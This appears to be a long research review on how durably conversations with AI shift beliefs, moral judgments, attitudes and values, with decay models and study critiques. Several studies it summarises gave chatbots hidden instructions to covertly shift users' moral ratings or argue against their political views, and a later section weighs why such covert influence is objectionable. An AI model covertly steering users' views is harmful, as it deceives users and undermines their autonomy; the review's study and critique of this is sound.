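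Appealing to values did not make a model more persuasive about a factual question. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. One version of the AI conversation was tailored to the information participants gave and another to their values. Both versions reduced belief in the claims, and their effects did not differ significantly.

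Correcting a belief does not necessarily make someone better at judging new claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants became better at telling true information from false while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy in judging new items without it declined over four weeks.

Some conversations are meant to change something closer to a value. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) concerns people's willingness to help strangers, but support for refugees is still an attitude towards one group. The follow-up came after only two weeks.

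The most encouraging result concerns intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 people, an AI helped the treatment group reflect instead of arguing for a conclusion. Two weeks later, their humility had risen by 0.41 standard deviations relative to the control group's, almost the same as immediately after the dialogue. Given the margin of error, the effect could still have shrunk by about half, and two weeks is short compared with the ten months over which most of the effect on policy opinions disappeared. But a person who stays readier to admit mistakes could apply that habit to other subjects, which they couldn't do with a new fact about one policy.

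## Conversations with AI about right and wrong

People draw on their values more directly when they judge an act to be wrong than when they rate a tax or a candidate. A few recent experiments have tested whether talking with AI changes such moral judgments, and in some of them participants answered questions again a week or more later.

### A chatbot that argued both ways

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, then talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden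 instructions to shift the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as cats and dogs. Participants rated the act again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated it once more about two weeks later.

The first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot raised considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a role. If it was above 5, the chatbot brought up motives, pressure and ways to repair the damage. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

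| Scenarios | People | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of persuasion shifted ratings significantly, and two weeks later the ratings still differed significantly from the first ones. The control ratings did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues write that the effects strengthened over time, but neither further shift after the conversation was statistically significant.

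### How ratings can move without persuasion

The chatbot almost always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway because of regression to the mean. An unusually high or low answer is often partly due to chance, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading, so the next answer is likely to be less extreme.

Suppose that 90 people all have the same settled view of the manager, a 6 out of 9, but their answers vary by chance, so that on any given day a third of them answer 4, a third 6 and a third 8. The chatbot argues for a stricter view with the 30 people who answered 4, and for a more lenient view with the 60 who answered 6 or 8, whose average is 7. If the conversations have no effect, everyone's answers will vary by chance again two weeks later, and both groups will average 6. The first group will seem to have become stricter by 2 points and the second more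 lenient by 1.

An ordinary control group would not reveal the problem. If another 90 people with the same settled view talk about cats, their high answers fall and their low answers rise, so their average stays at 6. The table's control row has the same weakness, because it combines scenarios that people first rated high with scenarios they first rated low.

Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and checked for it by splitting the control scenarios into those rated above 5 and those rated below 5. Within the session, ratings changed significantly for the discussed scenarios but not for either set of control scenarios. This is good evidence that the conversations had an immediate effect. But people can easily remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, so it is unlikely to change much by chance.

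Over the next two weeks, ratings fell significantly for the control scenarios that people had rated above 5, as regression to the mean predicts, but stayed about the same for the scenarios in which the chatbot had urged leniency. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. However, if only the control ratings fell, the gap that the conversation had opened must have narrowed. The check does not show how much of the effect remained, because it does not compare the total change from first rating to last between the discussed scenarios and control scenarios that started at a similar level.

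For the stricter direction, the corresponding control ratings also drifted upwards, though the analysis included only about 20 people. The rise of about 1.5 points in the table is large, and some of it may well be a lasting effect of the conversation, but the design makes it impossible to tell how much. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for each scenario would have solved the problem, because ratings would then have regressed equally in both groups.

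### Whether moral values changed

Even if the shifts lasted in full, they would only be changes in how people judge particular acts. Someone who hears that the manager was under pressure may judge him less harshly while caring about fairness as much as before. If she cared less about fairness, she should also become more lenient about the player in another scenario who passes the ball only to his friends.

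The experiment could not detect whether changed judgments about particular scenarios spread to a person's broader outlook. The chatbot often pushed the same person towards strictness on one scenario and leniency on the next, so any broader effects could have cancelled out. At the follow-up, participants rated the same eight scenarios again, and some may simply have remembered their last answer or the chatbot's best argument.

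Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and these ratings changed less consistently. Right after the conversations, they had moved slightly in the chatbot's direction overall, but this effect was gone two weeks later. In separate analyses of each direction, arguments for leniency had no significant effect at either point, and arguments for strictness had one only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that deciding on a punishment is a separate step from judging an act. They may be right, but a change in values should affect more than the one answer the chatbot was trying to shift.

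The researchers did not observe participants' behavior, and the sample was small and young, with an average age of 23. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one, and the researchers take this as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. Asking participants directly would have been a better test, because people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader.

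### Models that argue from duties or consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people judge moral questions in general, rather than a particular verdict. They built one version of GPT-4o to argue from duties, such as never harming an innocent person, and another to argue from consequences, such as saving as many people as possible. In a preregistered experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed all 20 with one of the two models, chosen at random, in about 49 exchanges per person, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone once more.

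Random assignment removes the regression problem, because people's first answers did not decide which model they talked with.

The researchers used a method called process dissociation to separate two reasons for rejecting a harmful act. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm would produce a greater benefit, so duties and consequences point in opposite directions. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both point towards rejecting it. The method gives each person two scores:

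consequences score = share of low-benefit harms rejected − share of high-benefit harms rejected

duties score = share of high-benefit harms rejected ÷ (1 − consequences score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten low-benefit harms and five of the ten high-benefit harms has a consequences score of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Her duties score is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. The table shows averages of the standardised scores, where 1 is about one standard deviation.

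| Model's arguments | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Duties | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duties | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Duties | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model raised the score it was designed to raise and left the other largely unchanged. The gap between the two groups' duties scores was 0.90 right after the discussions and 0.52 two weeks later, so about 58% of it remained. The gap in consequences scores fell from 0.94 to 0.77, so about 82% remained. These percentages are rough because both later gaps have a margin of error of more than a third of a standard deviation.

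This is better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong experiment provides. Lyu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people had internalised the models' principles. But participants had already discussed all 20 dilemmas they judged at the end, so they might have remembered their conclusions about each case rather than adopted a general principle. Twenty cases are a lot to remember for two weeks, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Testing participants on new dilemmas at the follow-up would have shown which explanation was right.

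Two weeks is also a short time. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, the thesis on free trade and a legal market in kidneys, found that similar arguments no longer had a significant effect after seven weeks.

Lyu and colleagues looked for wider effects in a second experiment, in which 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas with one of the models or judged them alone. Everyone then rated 11 policies, including freedom of choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, a near-total ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The researchers estimated indirect effects, which combine a model's effect on people's moral scores with the association between those scores and their policy views. By this measure, the model that argued from duties lowered people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies. The indirect effect on agreement with the abortion policy was about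 half a point on a seven-point scale. The model that argued from consequences had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

This suggests that talking about moral dilemmas can influence opinions on political issues that nobody mentioned. But an indirect effect is weaker evidence than a simple difference between groups, because the researchers did not randomise people's moral scores. People with high duties scores may oppose new policies for other reasons. The duties score also rises when people reject more of the proposed acts, so a general tendency to say no could both raise the score and lower support for policies as different as gun control and torture. Participants rated the policies in the same session, and the experiment had no follow-up.

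### A direct measure of value priorities

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values with Schwartz's own questionnaire. The experiment asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would prefer to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated 19 portraits of imaginary people, with no portrait appearing twice. Before advising on the second dilemma, three-quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

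The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. Participants who talked with them nevertheless gave more weight to personal goals, relative to social ones, than the control group did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, depending on the model, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Most of it came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, the part of Schwartz's circle that contains power and achievement. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points.

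The whole session took about half an hour, so the shift disappeared within minutes. Changing the dilemma may be part of the reason, since the models' remarks about one person's career had little bearing on another person's family. Either way, the conversation affected which values people had in mind more than the values they held. A film of mountains seems to have a similar effect.

The study also shows a weakness in using Schwartz's circle to check whether a change is real. Researchers subtract each person's average rating from their scores, so a rise in one group of values automatically lowers the scores for other values. In this experiment, concern for others appeared to fall, but the raw ratings had barely changed. A fall in the values on the opposite side of the circle is therefore more convincing when it also appears in the raw ratings.

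### Concern for strangers, animals and future people

In a larger trial, reported in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to no conversation or to about six exchanges with GPT-4o about transgender rights. The model tailored its arguments to the moral concerns each person had ranked highly in a questionnaire, such as suffering or respect for authority.

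The conversation raised warmth towards transgender people by about 4 points out of 100, after adjustment for initial warmth. A week later the difference was 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5. About three-quarters of the increase in stated willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition, had also disappeared. Agreement with legal protections did not appear to fade, but the later estimate was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for testing several models. More than half of each group did not return for the second survey, so these comparisons involve partly different people.

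People's willingness to act also doesn't reliably predict what they do. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) tested an AI model that described Latin American immigrants as fellow Americans. People who heard this were more willing to help immigrants, but the conversation had no significant direct effect on what they did. The best delayed test of behaviour is still the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

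Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that measures people's concern for animals or future generations weeks after a conversation with AI. Many people who want humanity's values to improve care about these groups. Neither group can befriend people or canvass door to door, so argument may be one of the few ways to increase concern for them.

### The same method works in both directions

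In Hong Kong, the same chatbot made people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others. But it pushed away from the middle of the scale only when someone's first rating was exactly 5, so the experiment mainly shows that it could moderate people's judgments from either side. Lyu and colleagues' experiment gives clearer evidence. It randomly assigned participants to a model that argued for duties or one that argued for consequences, and both models persuaded people. Philosophers have argued for centuries over which is the better guide, so if one model improved its users' morality, the other may have made it worse. Yet both effects were still there two weeks later.

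*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes experiments in which ChatGPT advised people for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgment whether or not ChatGPT gave reasons.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish being convinced by a model's reasons from deferring to the model. Being convinced can help someone grow morally, while deferring can prevent or even reverse that growth. Both can produce the same rating on a questionnaire, but asking participants in a follow-up to explain their new view or apply it to an unfamiliar case would probably reveal the difference.

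Requiring a model to be accurate favored the truth in conversations about conspiracy theories, because few facts support a false theory. The same requirement offers less protection in moral arguments, where a chatbot can truthfully mention family pressure to excuse the manager or the colleagues he passed over to condemn him. In a fairer test of whether a conversation improves people's judgment, participants would hear the best case on each side before deciding, and researchers would ask them again months later. Neither the Hong Kong experiment nor Lyu and colleagues' experiment did this.

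## Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argues a position

In most trials of AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen topic, so everyone hears the argument. A company that wanted to influence its users would have to wait for them to raise the subject or find a way to bring it up. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and hearing that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

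*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how much hidden persuasion achieves when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The experiment is also relevant to plans to improve people's values through AI systems they already use, which face the same problem of getting the message to people.

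### How the experiment worked

The researchers built their own assistant, which could search the web, help with code and hold spoken conversations. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

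In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for the next eight weeks:

- In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. If someone had no view, chance decided which side it argued.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the assistant without those instructions.
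- The open-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, then had one plainly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. The model had hidden instructions to wait for a natural opening, then add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. About 81% of each group answered the final survey, so drop-out is unlikely to have distorted the results.

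The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income.

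The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations. People whose assistant favoured the policy had an average of 3.0 such conversations, and people whose assistant opposed it had 1.8. The assistant did not always argue the intended side when it mentioned the policy. On average, people had only about 1.2 conversations in which the assistant clearly argued against their view.

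### Covert argument against one open conversation

The table compares each treatment with ordinary use of the assistant. Positive numbers are shifts towards the side the AI argued.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Time of measurement | End of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
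| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no policy item (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The policy item asked about a basic income of $1,500 a month. Velez and colleagues counted support as a vote for the policy and any other answer as a vote against it. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The covert effect on overall attitudes was only just significant on their preregistered one-tailed test. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign of an effect growing over the eight weeks.

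A badly written instruction or a weak model is unlikely to explain the small covert effect. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation.

### How often people hear an argument and how much it moves them

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* separates how persuasive a conversation is from how often such conversations happen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect on all users is an intention-to-treat effect, so it equals the share who receive the argument multiplied by the effect on those users.

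Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had heard the assistant argue against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of about 0.068 standard deviations on the people who heard the argument, assuming the instructions affected no one else.

If a passing mention had been as persuasive as an open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36), but it was 0.034. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the possible effect, and the weakness of the mentions reduced the remainder by about four-fifths. This weakness is not surprising, because covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones.

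Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the previous 24 hours, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week. Velez and colleagues did not plan this comparison, and people who often talk about money with a chatbot may differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern is consistent with a brief mention influencing people for a few days at most.

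The main obstacle to persuasion at scale seems to be getting people into a long conversation about a chosen subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American users' conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in the last week of September 2026. Only about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, although the midterm elections were weeks away. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. One reason could be that few conversations offer an opportunity to persuade, though successful covert persuasion would also be hard to notice.

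A company could instruct its chatbot to raise a subject more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with one short mention per conversation, the covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). They still used it about as much as the others did.

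### What remained after the persuasion stopped

Nobody measured the covert effect after the treatment ended. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect was already so small. The experiment therefore also doesn't show how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. In the earlier British trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation faded as much, it would have fallen to about 0.14 standard deviations, still four times the covert effect at the end of treatment.

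A separate test about social media did include follow-ups. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, while it gave the others a balanced account.

The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations while the instructions were active. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the initial shift. Between five and eight weeks after the first measurement, the estimates ranged from 0.06 to 0.08, and after about nine weeks the difference was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The test was not preregistered, but it had about 2,500 respondents at most of the follow-ups, and similar shares of both groups responded.

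This assistant also hid its aim, yet its initial effect was about five times that of the covert argument about basic income. The effects aren't strictly comparable because the topics and comparison groups differ, but they suggest that covert persuasion can work reasonably well when people discuss the subject at length.

The social media test mainly changed beliefs about harm. Participants became less likely to agree that heavy use damages young people's mental health or that scientists consider social media harmful. Their support for banning under-16s from social media did not change significantly.

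### What repeated conversations add

If one open conversation has a large effect that fades, several might have a larger or more lasting one. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults had four weekly conversations with an AI model. Each person kept the same model and the same topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and keep the person on topic, but no instructions to argue for a particular side.

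In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), the 770 participants rated after each conversation how strongly they still held their original position and how much the conversation had changed their views. Their conviction mostly stayed close to its level after the first conversation, and people who began very sure of their position rarely became much less so. Participants were more willing to say that their opinion had changed, especially if they trusted AI more. People may therefore feel that a conversation has influenced them while keeping their original view.

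Repeating the conversations had little detectable added effect, but the design could easily have missed one. The study had no control group without AI conversations, and no one rated their conviction before the first conversation, which might have produced the largest change. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four sessions. The study also ended with the last conversation, so it can't show whether four conversations have a more lasting effect than one.

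More frequent conversations may be more effective. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted some models to seek a personal relationship with the user and others to avoid one. By the end, belief that AI systems are really conscious was about 5 points higher out of 100 among people with a relationship-seeking model. In a separate study of people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points and not significant.

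Twenty conversations may have changed a general belief that a single conversation could not, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many. They also measured the single conversation's effect after a month and the repeated conversations' effect at the end of the programme, so the single conversation may have had a similar effect that faded within the month.

### How far the results apply

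The covert experiment tested one policy that most Americans rarely think about. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views. They paid participants to use the assistant and encouraged conversations about the economy, both of which probably gave it more chances to argue its position than ordinary use would.

Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than a determined company could achieve. The instructions allowed only one brief mention per conversation, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them warier.

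A chatbot trying to change people's values might find more openings than one arguing about basic income. People ask chatbots about quarrels, careers and ageing parents, and a model could emphasise kindness or fairness in any of these conversations. We can't tell from the experiment whether many small remarks like these would add up. People in the covert group whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift detectably more. But the overall effect was so small that the researchers could have missed an increase proportional to the number of arguments.

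### What changes if people choose the conversation

A voluntary programme that declared its aim would not have to wait for openings. Everyone who took part could have a full conversation, and an honest invitation would also make repeated conversations possible. The difficulty would be getting people to accept. Velez and colleagues emailed voters to recruit them for a paid study, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Many probably never opened the email, so this is a poor estimate of how many users would accept an offer from a chatbot they already knew.

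Disclosing the chatbot's aim may also make the conversations less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. A short warning that people can instruct AI to persuade, and that its answers may be selective, cut attitude change by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no significant further difference.

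*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a similar reduction among 1,500 British adults. A chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking with AI, so the label gave them little new information. When the researchers also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and quoted its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

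These studies may exaggerate how much being open about an intervention's aim weakens its effect. The instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted included an order to hide the aim, which would make most people suspicious. An honest programme would have no such order to reveal. In the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not substantially weaken its effect. However, moral questions may be more like contested policies than conspiracy theories, because there are good arguments on several sides.

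An open programme could compete with a covert one even if openness halved the effect of a conversation, from 0.36 to 0.18 standard deviations. If about one user in five took part, the average immediate shift across all users would match the 0.034 standard deviations that the covert assistant produced in eight weeks.

### The objection to covert influence

Covert influence would be objectionable even if it were more effective. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The covert assistant made ordinary arguments about basic income that a reader could weigh, but the reader did not know that someone had instructed it to argue against her view. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think covert influence is wrong because its purpose is concealed. Their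 results support the worry, since about half of the persuasive effect disappeared once people knew the purpose.

A company that wants its chatbot to steer people towards better values can publish those values, which lets users disagree or choose another product. This is true even if, as defenders of covert influence could argue, no chatbot is neutral. Hidden steering also does little to make people wiser. Like open persuasion, it can serve either side, since Velez and colleagues used almost identical instructions to argue for and against basic income.

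A programme that was discovered could also lose the trust it would need to recruit volunteers. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses comments from an experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated people on the online forum Reddit, and reports that an ethical backlash halted the experiment. A covert programme would be hard to keep secret, because outsiders can repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers start to favour one side.

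## Which effects last and which fade

Neither the length of a treatment nor the size of its initial effect reliably predicts how much of that effect remains months later. The table gives the latest follow-up for each of the main treatments, with effects in standard deviations unless otherwise noted.

| Treatment | Length | First effect | Latest follow-up | What remained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
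| Rokeach's self-confrontation | One session | Not measured on the day | 15–17 months | Higher rankings for freedom and equality | Value |
| Benevolence exercise | 30 minutes | Not measured in the same people | 4 weeks | 0.43 | Value |
| AI dialogue on intellectual humility | One dialogue | 0.41 | 2 weeks | About 100% | General disposition |
| AI discussion of moral dilemmas | About 49 exchanges | 0.90 (duties), 0.94 (consequences) | 2 weeks | 58% and 82% | Moral judgement |
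| Chatbot arguing about immoral acts | 5 minutes per act | 0.5 to 1.25 points out of 9 | 2 weeks | Unclear | Moral judgement |
| Men sharing army rooms with women | 8 weeks | More egalitarian views | 6 months | Nothing detectable | Attitude |
| Text game about Roma people | One session | 0.26 | 1 month | 0.16 (60%) | Attitude |
| Doorstep conversation about immigrants | 11 minutes | 0.11 after a week | 4.5 months | 0.08 (about 70%) | Attitude |
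| AI conversation about British policies | 14 minutes | 12.9 points out of 100 | 5–10 months | 1.9 points (14%) | Attitude |
| Covert AI argument | 8 weeks | 0.034 | None | Unknown | Attitude |
| AI conversation about a conspiracy theory | 8 minutes | 16.8 points out of 100 | 2 months | Nearly all | Belief |
| Awe films and writing tasks | Minutes | About 0 to 0.3 in Western countries | None | Unknown | Mostly attitudes and helping |
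| Mixed youth camps in India | 2 weeks | More friends of the other religion | 1 year | About 100% | Behaviour |
| AI conversation about a charity | 10 minutes | 21 pence out of £1 | 4.5 months | Nothing detectable | Behaviour |

Only two rows measure values directly, and neither result is secure, because Rokeach's control group was weak and the benevolence experiment was small.

The percentages are also measured from different starting points. The 70% for doorstep conversations is measured from one week after the visit, when part of the effect may already have faded. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, combined 18 experiments and found that about half of the immediate effect remained after ten days. If the doorstep effect also halved before the first survey, only about 35% of the immediate effect was left at the end.

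### The shape of the decay

Conversations with AI about British policies allow a rough test of whether effects fade at a steady rate. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% of the effect remained after a month in one set of conversations and 42% in another, or about 39% on average. If the same proportion survived each further month, the share left after *t* months would be:

share left = 0.39^t

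If 39% of an effect survived each month, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months, and an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 follow-up that 1.9 points, or 14%, remained. Some of those participants returned after only five months, but even then the expected share would be 0.9%, below the plausible range for the measured share, whose lower end is about 3%.

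A curve that falls fast and then slowly fits better. In one version, 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest shrinks by 71% a month:

share left = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.29^t

In another, the loss keeps slowing but never stops. From the first month onwards:

share left = 0.39 × t^(−0.45)

| Months since the conversation | Steady rate | Permanent part | Ever-slower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
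| 3 | 6% | 16% | 24% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 24 | Practically zero | 14% | 9% |

An effect with several parts would probably fade quickly at first and then more slowly, because the least durable parts disappear first. Politeness towards the researchers might vanish within a day, and a half-remembered statistic might be forgotten within weeks, while a few people change their minds for good.

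However, the 39% and the 14% come from different studies, with different AI models, participants and lengths of conversation. Nobody measured the 2026 effect after one month. If 82% of it remained then, losing the same share of the remainder each month would have left 14% after ten months. The comparison therefore rules out a steady rate only if the effects of the newer conversations faded about as fast in the first month as those of the older ones.

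Experiments with several follow-ups avoid this problem. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied inoculation, which warns people about a misleading claim or technique and shows them how to refute it. One text defended the scientific consensus on climate change. Its effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. If the effect had kept shrinking by the same percentage per day as in the first 8 days, it would have been about 0.07 at the last test, just below the plausible range for the measured effect, 0.09 to 0.47.

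Not every effect follows this pattern. In the social media test by Velez and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks. Losing the same proportion every three weeks would leave 0.036 after nine weeks, and the researchers found 0.03. These results fit a constant rate of decay, though the estimates are so small that chance could easily hide a change in the rate.

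### Why some effects last

In the 2026 policy experiments, the changes of opinion that AI produced did not fade proportionally faster than those that people produced. This offers little support for the idea, held by many psychologists, that attitudes last longer when people have thought hard about them. AI's long, fast replies may have given participants less opportunity to examine and dispute its claims than the humans' short, slow messages did, so if the idea were right, AI's effect should have faded faster.

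Maertens and colleagues also tested a game in which players spread invented fake news to learn how manipulation works. Playing is more active than reading a text, but the game's effect fell from 0.78 to 0.24 standard deviations in nine days and was no longer statistically significant. This isn't a clean test of effort either, because the game taught a broad skill, while the text defended a single fact, which may be easier to retain.

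There is better evidence that memory matters. Across the five inoculation experiments, people who remembered more of the treatment generally resisted misinformation better, and memory predicted this more strongly than motivation did. But this may be because attentive people both remember more and judge claims better. In the game experiment, playing a second version improved memory by about half a standard deviation compared with playing once, but neither group still showed a significant effect after 29 days.

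Memory may also matter less for opinions than for spotting manipulation. People have to remember a trick to recognise it, but they can keep an opinion after forgetting the argument that led them to it. Remembering the argument accurately made no difference in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, the thesis on free trade and kidney markets.

What kind of content people remember could matter too. Coppock treats an answer to a survey question as a weighted sum of considerations. Suppose a voter's view of a new tax depends on fairness and cost:

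view = 0.5 × fairness + 0.2 × cost

A speech that emphasizes fairness might temporarily raise the first weight to 0.8. A report that the tax would reduce pollution adds a new term instead. Coppock predicted that new information would outlast a change of emphasis, and his experiments strongly supported that prediction.

That is discouraging for efforts to change values, since prioritizing a value is more like giving weight to a consideration than believing a fact. But most of the treatments that changed emphasis only brought a consideration to mind, without trying to persuade people that it should always count for more. The effects of information can also fade quickly. According to Global Plant Council's *Science coverage of climate change can change minds briefly*, accurate reporting improved people's beliefs about climate change and increased their support for government action, but the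 improvement in beliefs was short-lived.

Some of the most persuasive examples of lasting effects involve friendships and habits, including the friendships from the Indian camps and the Iraqi footballers who kept training with Muslims. By contrast, *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* reports that Americans who talked with a supporter of the other party about their perfect day became much less hostile to that party. The drop was large enough to reverse about two decades of rising hostility, but it faded within three months.

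These comparisons involve different countries and outcomes, and friendship is itself one of the lasting effects. A better test would give all pairs the same conversation, then randomly choose which pairs get help staying in touch. Paluck and colleagues also note that contact programmes sometimes change behaviour without changing attitudes, and ask whether the behaviour would eventually revert.

Repeating an activity does not necessarily form a habit. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* reports a four-week study in which people's unaided accuracy declined. The decline was steeper within a session, after people had used the AI, which suggests dependence or fatigue.

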